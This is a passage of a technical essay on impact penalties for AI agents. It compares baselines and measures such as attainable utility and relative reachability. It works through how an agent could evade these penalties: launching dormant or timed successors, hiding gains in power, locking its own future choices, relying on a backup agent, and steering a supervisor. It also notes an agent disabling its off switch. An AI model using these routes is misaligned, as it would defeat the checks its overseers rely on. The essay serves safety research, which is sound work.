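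Designers usually fix one weakness of this baseline with inaction rollouts. Without them, an agent that drops a vase from a tall building receives almost no penalty, because the fall is already part of the baseline by the time the vase lands. A rollout predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and the penalty counts the difference. The vase breaks only in the prediction from the actual state, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

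Rollouts make the missing incentive easier to see. Vika describes a car that accelerates toward a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. If the agent does nothing more, the car will hit the pedestrian. The agent is therefore penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default and adds no further penalty, but braking may add one because it departs from the default. The plain inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it compares the outcome with a world where the car never left and the pedestrian is alive.

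Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain when to allow offsetting. The agent should undo effects that were only a means to its goal, such as a door it opened to go shopping, but not the consequences of completing the task, such as a vase left unbroken, since these are often the reason anyone set the task. They suggest drawing a causal graph, finding the goal node, and forbidding the agent to interfere with its children. In the ticket example, the assistant could delete the temporary folders it had created but couldn't provoke new complaints. The proposal needs a correct graph and a task with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward gradually, such as answering tickets all year.

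Vika prefers to keep the inaction baseline and change the reward. If the agent earns points for every step at which the vase is intact, it loses more points by breaking the vase than it saves in penalties. If the assistant earned two points a week for every complaint avoided, it would lose 300 points by causing 150 new complaints and save only 150 points in penalties. Where such a reward isn't feasible and the agent earns points only occasionally, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time it earns some.

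Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the same state. An agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays done also has a reason to resist being switched off.

The divergence over whole histories handles the door without any of this. Suppose a person who has opened the door closes it 99% of the time. An agent that always closes it adds 0.01 nats to the penalty, and one that always leaves it open adds 4.6. The divergence also heavily penalizes putting the rescued vase back on the belt, if the trusted person would never do that. The distinction between wanted and unwanted offsetting comes from the base policy's habits, at least in situations where the designers know those habits.

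### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a sensible default for a cleaning robot, but a moving car will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, which the crash would have done anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver in the middle of a trip, the car is already moving in the starting state, and doing nothing from then on would also lead to a crash.

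Rollouts have the same defect on a smaller scale. Each one forecasts what happens if the agent takes its next action and then stops acting, so the forecast for an agent that jumps never includes a proper landing. Lindner and colleagues recommend forecasting with a different policy, perhaps the agent's current one.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but point out that such defaults are hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider using a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility with colleagues, proposed training a "dumber" policy that captures what normally happens and using it instead of inaction at each step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related idea from Vanessa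 Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that hands every decision to a human, though the comparison is of performance, not impact.

All these proposals lead toward a base policy, which designers with a divergence penalty already have. For them the choice of baseline is less arbitrary than premise 4 suggests. They still have to decide where the comparison starts. It can start at the beginning of the task, as in the table above, or at the latest step:

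$$s^b_t=T_{\pi_0}(s_{t-1}).$$

The second version repairs the driving examples. A human driver on a winding road steers, so the seat stays dry in the comparison world and the agent is penalized for spilling coffee. A human driver at a red light brakes, so running the light now counts as the deviation. The second version also removes the reward for provoking customers. Once complaints have dropped to 50, the agent is compared with a clerk in a company with 50 complaints, who would not set out to cause 150 more.

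This baseline has its own weaknesses. The agent isn't penalized for harm that the base policy would also do. If human drivers spill coffee on one trip in ten, the agent may do the same without penalty. The baseline also requires knowing what the base policy would do in situations that only the agent would create. Nobody has recorded how a careful driver handles a family car at 250 kilometers an hour, and Cohen and colleagues showed that a learned imitation is least trustworthy when something happens for the first time. Branching from the latest step can also miss delayed effects unless designers add rollouts.

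If the designers use KL divergence to measure deviation, this penalty is again no stricter than one on outputs. To get a separate safeguard, they have to measure the size of changes in the world, and such measures are the most exposed to ripple effects.

### Ripple effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call ripple effects the fundamental challenge for impact measures. Their baseline is the world where nobody ever turns the AI on. They imagine a start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and compare the future if the signal arrives with the future if it doesn't. Those two futures differ physically everywhere, because even the smallest difference in the position of some particles spreads to others and never quite dies out.

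Counting the things an action affects is a poor measure of impact because, given enough time, every action affects everything within its causal reach. If there are $N$ such things, every option open to the assistant has the same penalty, $\mu N$, so the penalty has no influence on the choice. Unreachability failed in this way on a small scale in the sushi restaurant. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar failure in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner and pushing it aside are both irreversible, so unreachability gave both the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent pushed the box into the corner.

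Measuring the size of effects doesn't solve the problem in a chaotic system such as the weather. Suppose a disturbance doubles every day until the weather differs from the baseline as much as it can. A disturbance that starts at one billionth of that maximum difference reaches it in 30 days. From then on, a day of answering tickets has changed the weather as much as a deliberate attempt to change it, so an agent that would benefit from a storm can cause one without increasing its penalty.

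A graver difficulty arises when inaction avoids the ripple charge and every action incurs it. Take the 1,000 tickets again, and let the assistant earn a point for each ticket that anyone closes. If it does nothing, colleagues close 200 and give 20 refunds. If it works like the clerk, 600 tickets are closed, with 60 refunds. The refund program closes all 1,000 with 1,000 refunds. The designers choose inaction as the baseline and charge $\mu$ points for each refund above 20, plus a ripple charge of $\rho\mu$ for acting at all. Working like the clerk beats doing nothing if

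$$\mu<\frac{400}{40+\rho},$$

and beats the refund program if $\mu>400/940$, or about 0.43. Without ripples, any weight between 0.43 and 10 works. Once $\rho$ exceeds 900, no weight works, and the assistant either does nothing or refunds everyone.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this outcome. The natural way to set the weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility, replaces the fixed weight with one that changes as the agent runs, and proves limits on how often violations occur. This is a better way to find a workable weight, but it can't find one when the measure gives nearly the same penalty to every action.

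### Counting only what the agent could foresee

As a remedy, Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of particular courses of events. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Eating apricots instead of biscuits changes how the voter feels about the candidates, and Alice wins instead of Bob. The breakfast decided the election, but nobody could have predicted which way, and beforehand Alice's chance of winning was the same with either breakfast.

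This removes most ripples. Suppose a storm forms whenever an odd number of 1,001 small events occur. The assistant controls one of them, and each of the others independently has a 1% chance of occurring. However the other events turn out, the assistant's choice decides whether a storm forms. But if it knows only the probabilities, its choice changes the probability it assigns to a storm by $0.98^{1000}$, or less than two in a billion.

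Lindner and colleagues also favored comparing probabilities, and wrote in 2021 that to their knowledge nobody had turned the idea into a working method. The occupancy penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues come close, but they use the base policy as the baseline instead of inaction. Armstrong and Levinstein had to reject KL divergence because the world with their AI turned on has zero probability in a world where it stays off, which makes the divergence infinite. An AI is active in both worlds if we compare an assistant acting on its own policy with the same machine running the clerk's policy. The divergence between those worlds is finite as long as the clerk might have produced the same outputs. By the data-processing inequality, it also can't exceed the divergence between the two policies' outputs, however far their effects spread. Premise 4's claim about ripple effects therefore doesn't hold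 for a divergence from the base-policy world.

Restricting the penalty to foreseeable effects can leave serious harm unpenalized. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will kill ten people in a city of a million, and it can't tell which ten. Each resident's chance of dying rises by one in 100,000. The largest change in any one resident's prospects is therefore tiny, while expected total deaths rise by ten. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable depends on whether the designers describe the world by individual residents or by total deaths.

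The penalty also depends on what the agent knows. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could lower its measured impact by altering its model of the world until it believed its actions changed little. They think the incentive is stronger than for ordinary reward tampering, because the distorted model would also help the agent reach goals in the real world. Learning more raises measured impact instead. Lindner and colleagues expect the agents that predict best to be the most likely to do nothing, because they can foresee more of their ripple effects. Making the agent worse at prediction would hardly be a solution, since it needs the same ability to avoid doing harm.

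### Describing the world more coarsely

Armstrong and Levinstein's second remedy is to ignore atoms and describe the world by a very long list of broad variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With millions or billions of them, they hope, no agent could gain great power without disturbing some. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent only estimates how its own activity would change them. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, and $X$ is the event that the AI is turned on, one version of the penalty is

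$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

In this form, the measure becomes weaker as the list grows. With billions of variables, any complete combination of values is extremely improbable. If no combination has a probability above one in a trillion, with or without the AI, then $R$ can't exceed one in a trillion, even if the AI moves the world into combinations that would never otherwise have occurred. Comparing the variables one at a time avoids this flaw, but it misses changes in which values occur together if each variable's own distribution stays the same.

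Chaos can also affect coarse variables. Next month's air pressure in Dhaka, for example, is part of the weather, which is chaotic. Lindner and colleagues note that ripple effects reach such broad features too. They add that an advanced agent might revise its own description of the world to predict better, and the designers would then no longer control how coarse that description is.

Broad variables aren't necessarily important, either. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years the planets will be noticeably off their present orbits. Measured by displaced mass, that impact is enormous. All living people together make up less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so killing everyone would be trivial by the same measure, and an agent might even do it to keep the planets in their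 present orbits.

Lindner and colleagues make the point with a more ordinary case. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions produce mostly harmless oxygen, while others produce a smaller mass of poison. The penalty favors the poison, and changing its weight doesn't help, because the weight applies equally to harmful and harmless waste.

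### Asking people which changes matter

The remaining reply is to learn from people which changes count. Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on human judgments of impact, much as developers train chatbots on human judgments of quality. They expect this to be easier than learning human values in full. Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether to invade Poland, but both would have called the invasion a large impact. If two people's impact functions $d_A$ and $d_B$ do differ, designers can play safe and use

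$$d_{A,B}=\max(d_A,d_B).$$

The model also needs to be accurate only for small impacts. For large ones, the penalty just has to steer the agent back, and an overestimate only makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

These are advantages, but caution also has drawbacks when many people are involved. Among 1,000 customers, someone probably thinks any change to the refund rules is momentous, and taking the maximum over everyone gives that person a veto. Naiff and Goel also concede that the agent may learn to exploit errors in the learned measure. People can rate only the effects they understand. They would be good at rating an emptied refund account but bad at rating a program that changes how the company's other software behaves two years later.

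Researchers turned to impact measures because "change little" seemed simpler to specify than "do what people value", and using any human judgment gives up some of that simplicity. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, both she and Turner accept that ranking ordinary side effects will probably require some information about what people value. Turner thinks that preventing an AI from seizing power may not. A learned impact measure may still be easier to get right than a complete account of human values, but it isn't value-neutral.

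### Charging for what other people do

Suppose the designers have dealt with ripple effects and now compare the assistant's world with the clerk's. An empty inbox usually leads the supervisor to move two clerks, so this decision is foreseeable, and it adds two to the penalty. The assistant can avoid this increase by influencing the supervisor. It might leave 400 tickets open until after the weekly staffing meeting, or send the supervisor last week's figures.

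An agent penalized for other people's actions has a reason to control them, a problem Turner calls clinginess. Under a starting-state baseline, this incentive applies to everything people do, including eating sushi. Under inaction and base-policy baselines, it applies only to what people do differently because of the agent. That is far less, but it includes most of the good that comes from the agent's work. Jeremy Gillen expected the same problem with any rule over whole histories.

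Controlling people is itself a large departure from the baseline, so a good deviation measure would penalize drastic methods heavily. The penalty might then lead the agent to influence people as little as possible, which is often desirable. This reply is stronger for an agent that would lock the supervisor in an office than for one that sends an old report. The old report hardly changes the world, and its main effect is that the supervisor does what they would have done anyway, which counts as an improvement under the measure.

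If designers stop penalizing an agent for other people's decisions, the agent can do its damage through people, for example by persuading or frightening a colleague into running the refund program. To penalize those cases but not the supervisor's, designers need to separate manipulation from ordinary influence, and no one has found a way to do so without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

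The baseline affects whether and when the assistant is penalized for someone's reaction. Under stepwise inaction without rollouts, the supervisor's decision comes a day after the assistant's last reply and is already part of the baseline, so the assistant isn't penalized for it, or for anything else it gets people to do after a delay. With rollouts, the assistant is penalized for both before they happen. Both settings treat the empty inbox and the threat the same way.

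### Exempting the consequences of the task

An apparently milder solution is to exempt whatever follows from the completed task. If an agent's job is to paint cars pink, the owners will notice, and some will be delighted. The designers don't want the agent to blur the owners' vision to reduce its impact, so they might exempt every effect of the cars being pink.

This exempts too much. The agent could paint the cars with pink microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the job is done, and their spread would be exempt because it is an effect of the painted cars, just as the owners' delight is. The causal graph that Lindner and colleagues propose would also exempt the spread if designers used it to decide which effects to penalize and not only which ones the agent may undo, because the owners' reactions and the spreading machines are both downstream of the goal.

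How typical a consequence is doesn't always show whether it is acceptable. The test works for painting a car pink, since almost any way of doing it surprises the owner and very few lead to a plague of machines. But an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radiation as it can, even if most ways of shutting one down release more.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer a more precise version of the idea. They imagine an AI that recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a later announcement, $A$, that the recommended stock outperformed all the others. The penalty compares the world with the AI, given $A$, with a world where the AI was off, somebody picked a stock at random, and $A$ came true by luck. Getting rich then adds nothing to the penalty, because people get rich in both worlds, but everything else the AI does still counts. They add that $A$ should not be too improbable without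 the AI, so that the world without it is fairly normal.

In the ticket example, the designers would compare the assistant's day with days when the clerk cleared the whole inbox. The supervisor also moves two clerks on those days, so the assistant incurs no penalty for the move and has no reason to prevent it. The spread test no longer counts against the penalty, at least for this reaction.

The drawback appears in the leak test. Suppose the clerk clears all 1,000 tickets by hand one day in 10,000, and with a program one day in 1,000. Then a program did the work on about 91% of the days in the comparison, and on about one in 22 of all the days compared, the program refunded everyone unread. Launching the refund program for certain used to diverge from the clerk's behavior by 9.9 nats, but it diverges by only 3.1 when the comparison is limited to days that end with a cleared inbox. The more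 an achievement exceeds what the clerk could do by hand, the larger the share of compared days on which the clerk delegated.

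## Whether impact measures stop delegation

A penalty based on the number of refunds applies whether the assistant empties the refund account itself or starts a program that does. Two of the best-known deviation measures, attainable utility and relative reachability, measure what the agent could do rather than counting refunds or any other feature of the world directly. What the agent could do can stay the same while a successor acts on its behalf. The dilemma is therefore wrong to assume that, for every impact measure, counting everything downstream at least stops the agent from avoiding the penalty by delegating.

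### Measuring what the agent could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the idea that damage makes many goals harder to reach and power makes many goals easier. Designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which don't have to include anything they care about. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing and $R$ for the task reward, attainable utility preservation trains the agent on

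$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to have as many refunds as possible given today, by anyone. The assistant could give 200 by hand. Someone now offers it administrator rights that would let it give 1,000, but it must accept them at once or lose them. Accepting would change its attainable refunds by 800, so the fraction would be 4. Deleting its own access to the refund system would change them by 200, so the fraction would be 1. The assistant would incur the penalty for either action even if it never gave a refund.

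Relative reachability penalizes only losses. Let $C(x;y)$ be the agent's ability to get from state $x$ to state $y$, which is the largest expected value of $\gamma^N$ it can achieve when the trip takes $N$ steps. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose is then

$$d(s_t;s^b_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(C(s^b_t;s)-C(s_t;s),\,0\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states and $s^b_t$ the baseline state. Accepting administrator rights adds nothing to this penalty, but deleting the access does.

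Both measures are agent-indexed, because they are defined by what this particular agent could achieve. Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions", a long list of broad variables such as air pressure in Dhaka, describes only the world, so the value of each variable is the same no matter who changed it.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five small gridworlds, with 30 auxiliary reward functions drawn at random. The full version, which used a stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, passed all five tests. Versions with a fixed inaction baseline or without the penalty on gains failed in the same ways as in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. But the agents could only move in four directions or stay put, so none could delegate.

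### Two buttons and a successor

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a thought experiment that adds a successor to a gridworld of this kind. A robot earns its reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal pays one point the first time any robot steps on a red button. The penalty depends on how well the robot could do at that goal, and so on how quickly it could get the red button pressed. The parts for a second robot are next to the first.

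The robot starts eight moves from the red button. If $\gamma=0.9$, its attainable value for the red goal is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. Nothing happens in this world unless a robot acts, so under the inaction baseline the comparison value stays at 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one. When the robot is one square from the red button, its attainable value is 0.9, which gives a penalty of 0.47 even if it walks past. To avoid all penalties, it has to take a long corridor that never comes within eight squares of the red button.

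So the first robot builds the second, programs it to walk down the short corridor, and stays in place. It is still eight moves from the red button, and its attainable value is still 0.43. The second robot reaches the blue button, and the first earns its reward without a penalty.

The penalty still constrains the successor. If the successor stepped on the red button, the first robot could collect the red goal's point by waiting, so the penalty would rise as the successor approached the button. The first robot must also be unable to redirect the successor. If the first robot could shout "go south" and the successor would obey, the successor's position would count as part of what the first robot could do. Under these conditions, a rule against gaining the power to press the red button weakens into a rule against pressing it.

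In the ticket example, the assistant can write a program that accepts the administrator rights and ignores all further instructions. The program closes all 1,000 tickets unread and gives no refunds. The assistant can still give 200 refunds by hand, as before, so the penalty is zero. The program on the company's server could now refund everyone, but the measure doesn't count that power because the assistant doesn't have it.

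Delegation doesn't evade twenty billion questions with a fixed inaction baseline. If refunds are on the list, 1,000 refunds instead of 20 make a gap of 980 whether the assistant or the program gives them. But such a measure restricts only the use of power, not power itself. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an extremely powerful AI could take control and set the listed variables to any values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it takes control.

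### Power the agent has to keep

Armstrong finds that limits on losing power work much better. Suppose the penalty applies only when the first robot becomes less able to get the red button pressed, and the successor needs the first robot's legs. If the first robot gives its legs to a successor that ignores its orders, it can no longer reach the button, and its attainable value falls to zero. The successor can't restore that value by pressing the button, because the red goal gives reward only once, leaving none to attain afterwards. It can preserve the value only by obeying the first robot's orders, so that the first robot can still have the button pressed.

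To hide a gain, the agent needs a successor it can't command, but to avoid a loss, it needs one it can command. Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses, so the agent has to meet both requirements, which makes evasion harder but not impossible. Armstrong describes a successor that obeys an order to press the red button but always stays far enough away that obeying takes exactly as long as the first robot would have needed in the baseline world. He compares this to a person who carries little cash but keeps a bank card.

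With many auxiliary goals, the successor has to satisfy many such conditions at once, and Armstrong doesn't construct such a successor for a realistic case. He argues that a capable agent also has many more actions to choose from, and that the penalty doesn't have to be zero as long as it is lower than the penalty for doing the work directly.

Limits on gaining power matter most for keeping control of an agent. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because an agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that is off. Without that half of the penalty, their agent disabled its off switch. Naiff and Goel add that unchecked gains undermine reachability measures, because a powerful enough agent can make large changes and still be able to reverse them. A program with administrator rights could delete every ticket and keep a private copy. It could still return the inbox to any state,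 but customers would be left waiting for answers.

The agent doesn't need a successor either. Armstrong traces the problem to measures that depend on what the agent could do later, because the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own later choices. If the first robot could lock its steering while it walked, it could take the short corridor itself, since it would be unable to turn toward the red button. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* points out that the robot gives up little by doing this. It never wanted to press the red button, so it rules out only actions it would not have taken.

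### An idle agent with a busy successor

Under stepwise inaction, the choice of measure hardly matters. The penalty compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing, so if the agent does nothing,

$$\sum_i|Q_i(s,\varnothing)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|=0,$$

whatever its successor is doing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, also by Armstrong, extends the point to every deviation measure, including twenty billion questions. When the assistant sits idle, the actual world and the comparison world both contain the running program and the refunds it has given so far, and the gap between two identical worlds is zero. Raising the penalty's weight can't help, because any weight times zero is zero.

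The assistant must still avoid a penalty when it launches its successor. In Armstrong's gridworld, the first robot programs its successor to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns, the first robot could still walk straight to the red button, so its attainable value doesn't change when it switches the successor on. Afterwards, the first robot stands still.

### What forecasts catch

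In the discussion under that post, Krakovna objects that nobody should use stepwise inaction without rollouts (forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing more), because without them it misses all delayed effects, not only those that successors cause.

Turner and colleagues give an example with an off switch and an auxiliary goal of one point for every step the agent stays on. At $\gamma=0.996$, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. Their version with rollouts forecasts nine steps and compares an agent that is still running with one that has been off for most of that time, which gives a much larger penalty.

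Rollouts also include a successor's actions, because the successor keeps acting in the forecast while the agent does nothing. If the measure counts refunds, the forecast with the refund program has 1,000 refunds and the forecast without it has 20, so the measure penalizes the assistant for 980 refunds when it launches the program. Krakovna argues that Armstrong's second robot avoided a penalty because it never affected the one thing the auxiliary goal was about. Designers could include goals that any active successor would affect, such as being in any state other than the one just before the launch.

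Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, gave two answers. One was that this would require a general definition of a successor, but Krakovna replied that designers need to recognize only the starting state, which seems right. The other, which is harder to dismiss, was that a penalty at launch doesn't deter the agent unless it exceeds the penalty for doing useful work directly. A successor can control its effects on the measured goals very precisely, and once it is running, the agent incurs no further penalty. Designers will have set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and launching a successor may be the useful action with the smallest penalty.

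Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other options matters, and explained that launching a successor in effect replaces stepwise inaction with a fixed inaction baseline that starts at the launch. For example, an agent that drives a car along a road with 100 bends incurs a penalty at every bend, because each forecast without steering ends in a crash. If it instead launches a driving program while the car is parked, it can then sit idle, and the only comparison is between a parked car and a completed trip. If each comparison produces one point of penalty, delegation reduces the total from 100 to 1.

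Forecasts also have to cover everything the successor will do. A nine-step forecast leaves out whatever a program does after staying dormant for ten steps. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a discounted average over all future steps, but a successor can still evade that by waiting longer, as it can with an occupancy penalty.

Designers create another loophole if they forecast with one policy and compare with another. Suppose the forecasts assume that the assistant will keep answering tickets like the clerk, but the penalty still compares each step with doing nothing. The assistant can launch a program that refunds everyone as soon as the assistant stops behaving like the clerk. No forecast includes any refunds. The assistant then goes idle, which matches the comparison at every later step. Armstrong recommends using the same policy for both. If both use the clerk's policy, the penalty can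 count going idle as a departure, and the next forecast includes the refunds that going idle triggers.

Krakovna first suspected that the stepwise baseline was the whole cause of the problem and expected attainable utility with a fixed inaction baseline to avoid it. The corridor example is evidence against this for gains in power. The baseline is the main cause of failure under stepwise inaction, where every measure fails once the agent is idle, but under a fixed baseline the outcome depends on which measure is used.

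### Turner's position

Turner thought the problem was real but probably fixable. A commenter on Armstrong's longer post suggested that impact measures would need richer rules about who is accountable for what. Turner replied that responsibility was a red herring and that simple measures already worked well in complex environments. The evidence for this was about side effects, and scaling to larger environments doesn't test whether an agent will delegate.

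Turner's own fix was to drop the auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal, on the reasoning that agents mostly seek power for the sake of their own goals. A successor that kept this penalty at zero would have to prevent the agent from becoming better able to achieve its main goal, so the agent would have no reason to build it.

Armstrong also described a way around this, though Turner notes that Ofer had pointed it out first. The successor adjusts its starting time. Suppose the assistant can finish the ticket program at noon. It writes the program to wait until one o'clock before closing every ticket, or to start immediately if the assistant takes an hour off and finishes it at one. The tickets close at the same time either way, so continuing to write the program never looks better than pausing, and the comparison with inaction gives no penalty.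 Once the program is running, the assistant does nothing.

Turner largely agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change what the penalty measures. But earlier objections to attainable utility had turned out to be fixable design faults, and Turner expected the same of this one. That forecast is reasonable given the method's history, though none of Turner's other repairs had resolved this objection.

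### Offsetting or delegation

These results favor different baselines for preventing offsetting and preventing delegation. Stepwise inaction penalizes an effect once, when the agent acts, so the agent can't recover the penalty by undoing the effect. For the same reason, it adds no penalties after the agent stops acting, so a successor's later effects don't count. A fixed inaction baseline keeps comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so a successor's effects still count, but undoing them reduces the penalty.

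| Penalty | Can the agent gain by offsetting? | Can it evade the penalty through a successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no forecasts | No | Yes, once it is idle |
| Stepwise inaction with long forecasts, world-only measure | Only through a successor | In part, because it pays once, at launch |
| Fixed inaction, agent-indexed measure | Yes | Yes for gains in power, mostly no for losses |
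| Fixed inaction, world-only measure | Yes | No |

The second row's apparent compromise doesn't escape the conflict, as Krakovna's description of the launch shows. If the assistant whose good replies reduce weekly complaints from 200 to 50 writes those replies itself, it is penalized for the forecast difference of 150 complaints, and provoking new ones would only increase the penalty. If it instead launches a program that writes the same replies and later provokes 150 complaints, both worlds have 200 complaints at the end of the forecast. A comparison at that point gives the assistant no penalty, because it has delegated the offsetting along with the work. Averaging over the whole forecast would penalize it for the weeks in between, which reduces the advantage of delegating, but the penalty would still be smaller if the program restored the complaints earlier.

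So the dilemma recurs inside impact measures. Counting everything downstream closes the delegation loophole when the impact measure tracks the state of the world against a baseline fixed before the agent acted. But this kind of measure has the strongest form of the offsetting problem. It also requires designers to choose the variables, which agent-indexed measures were partly meant to avoid.

These results leave open whether the conflict can be avoided. Designers could penalize the largest gap so far, using a fixed baseline and a world-only measure. This would stop bad offsetting and delegation, because the successor's effects would count and undoing them wouldn't reduce the penalty. But the rule would also tolerate new harm and leave temporary effects in place. After complaints had dropped to 50, they could rise to 350 without further penalty, because both numbers are 150 away from the baseline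 of 200. A robot that had opened the front door would have no reason to close it.

### Two agents that back each other up

Even a fixed baseline with a world-only measure can fail when there are multiple agents. Armstrong noticed that if two AIs share a task, and each would take over if the other did nothing, neither makes much difference alone. Suppose the company runs two assistants, and either would launch the refund program if the other didn't. If one stayed idle, the other would still refund 1,000 customers, so each assistant finds no difference between the actual world and the one in which it stayed idle. If both had stayed idle, there would have been only 20 refunds.

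An agent might create this situation for itself by building a backup during one task and relying on it during the next. If the baseline restarts with each task, it includes the backup once the next task begins. A baseline fixed before the first task prevents this, because the backup doesn't exist in a world where the agent never acted. But a penalty that runs across tasks also gives the agent reasons to plan across them, such as by steering its supervisors toward assignments with less impact.

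Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist or what they produce. If each assistant calculates its penalty as though the other were switched off, each finds the gap of 980. They call this a patch for one issue. AIs can still have a large effect together, as their own design for achieving large effects safely shows. In that design, two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob supplies the other, and each assumes that the other AI is off. On that assumption the laser would miss, so each counts its own impact as low, but together they deflect the asteroid.

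Two assistants could combine harmful contributions in the same way. One might prepare a list of every customer's bank details and the other a program that pays everyone on such a list, though neither contribution does much alone. A joint baseline in which both assistants are off would catch both the shared refund program and the divided one, but designers would have to know which systems to switch off together.

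An ordinary divergence penalty avoids the backup problem because it doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Each assistant that is certain to launch the refund program diverges from the clerk by 9.9 nats, whatever the other assistant would have done. That is still a small penalty for 1,000 refunds.

### Making successors inherit the rules

A more recent paper, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), keeps attainable utility but doesn't rely on it to control successors. Its agent is meant to accept correction and shutdown, and has five aims in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The impact penalty is a version of attainable utility with stepwise inaction, adapted for an agent that can't observe everything. Launching another agent is a separate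 "spawn" action, and whatever the agent spawns has to inherit the same five aims.

With inheritance, the successor has its own impact penalty and has to wait for approval, so the first agent gains little by going idle and leaving the work to it. Nayebi proves that for agents without such a guarantee, for example after an attacker has changed their aims, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

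The rule covers successors created by the spawn action. Nayebi also gives writing as an example of a possible action, and a program that the assistant writes to a folder could start running without a spawn command. As a second safeguard, the assistant must wait for a human to approve the file, but that human would still need to recognize what the file does.

Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many steps is also narrower than it first appears. It requires the safety margin for each priority to exceed

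$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where the $\alpha$s are the weights of the five aims in descending order and $B$ is the largest possible task reward. The margin for low impact can't be larger than $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is always more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. An agent with that discount factor gives an outcome three rounds away less than 0.14% of the weight of an immediate one, so the proof doesn't cover an agent patient enough to build a successor for the sake of what it will do next month.

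## Counting only successors

Nayebi lets an agent spawn only agents with the same five aims. More generally, designers could count only the outputs of the assistant and its successors, so they wouldn't need a baseline. In the ticket example, they would count the refund program's replies but not the supervisor's decision to move two clerks.

Designers would need to use the clerk as the norm for each successor's outputs, because scoring a program by its actual mechanism adds nothing to the penalty. With that norm, the penalty for launching the refund program is 2,312 nats instead of 9.9. Designers then have to decide which descendants count as successors.

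### Descendants that are agents

One option is to count only descendants that are agents, which Kenton and colleagues define as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different consequences.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can move left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Let $M$ be the mouse's move, $X$ its final position and $C$ whether it gets the cheese. A tilde marks each variable's mechanism. The arrows are

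$$M\to X\to C,\qquad \tilde X\to\tilde M,\qquad \tilde C\to\tilde M.$$

Moving right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and moving left gets it 30% of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten and the mouse learns of this, the two figures swap and the mouse goes left. It would also go left if the ice got so bad that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. The arrows into $\tilde M$ record these changes of policy, and they make the mouse an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it has no such arrows, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

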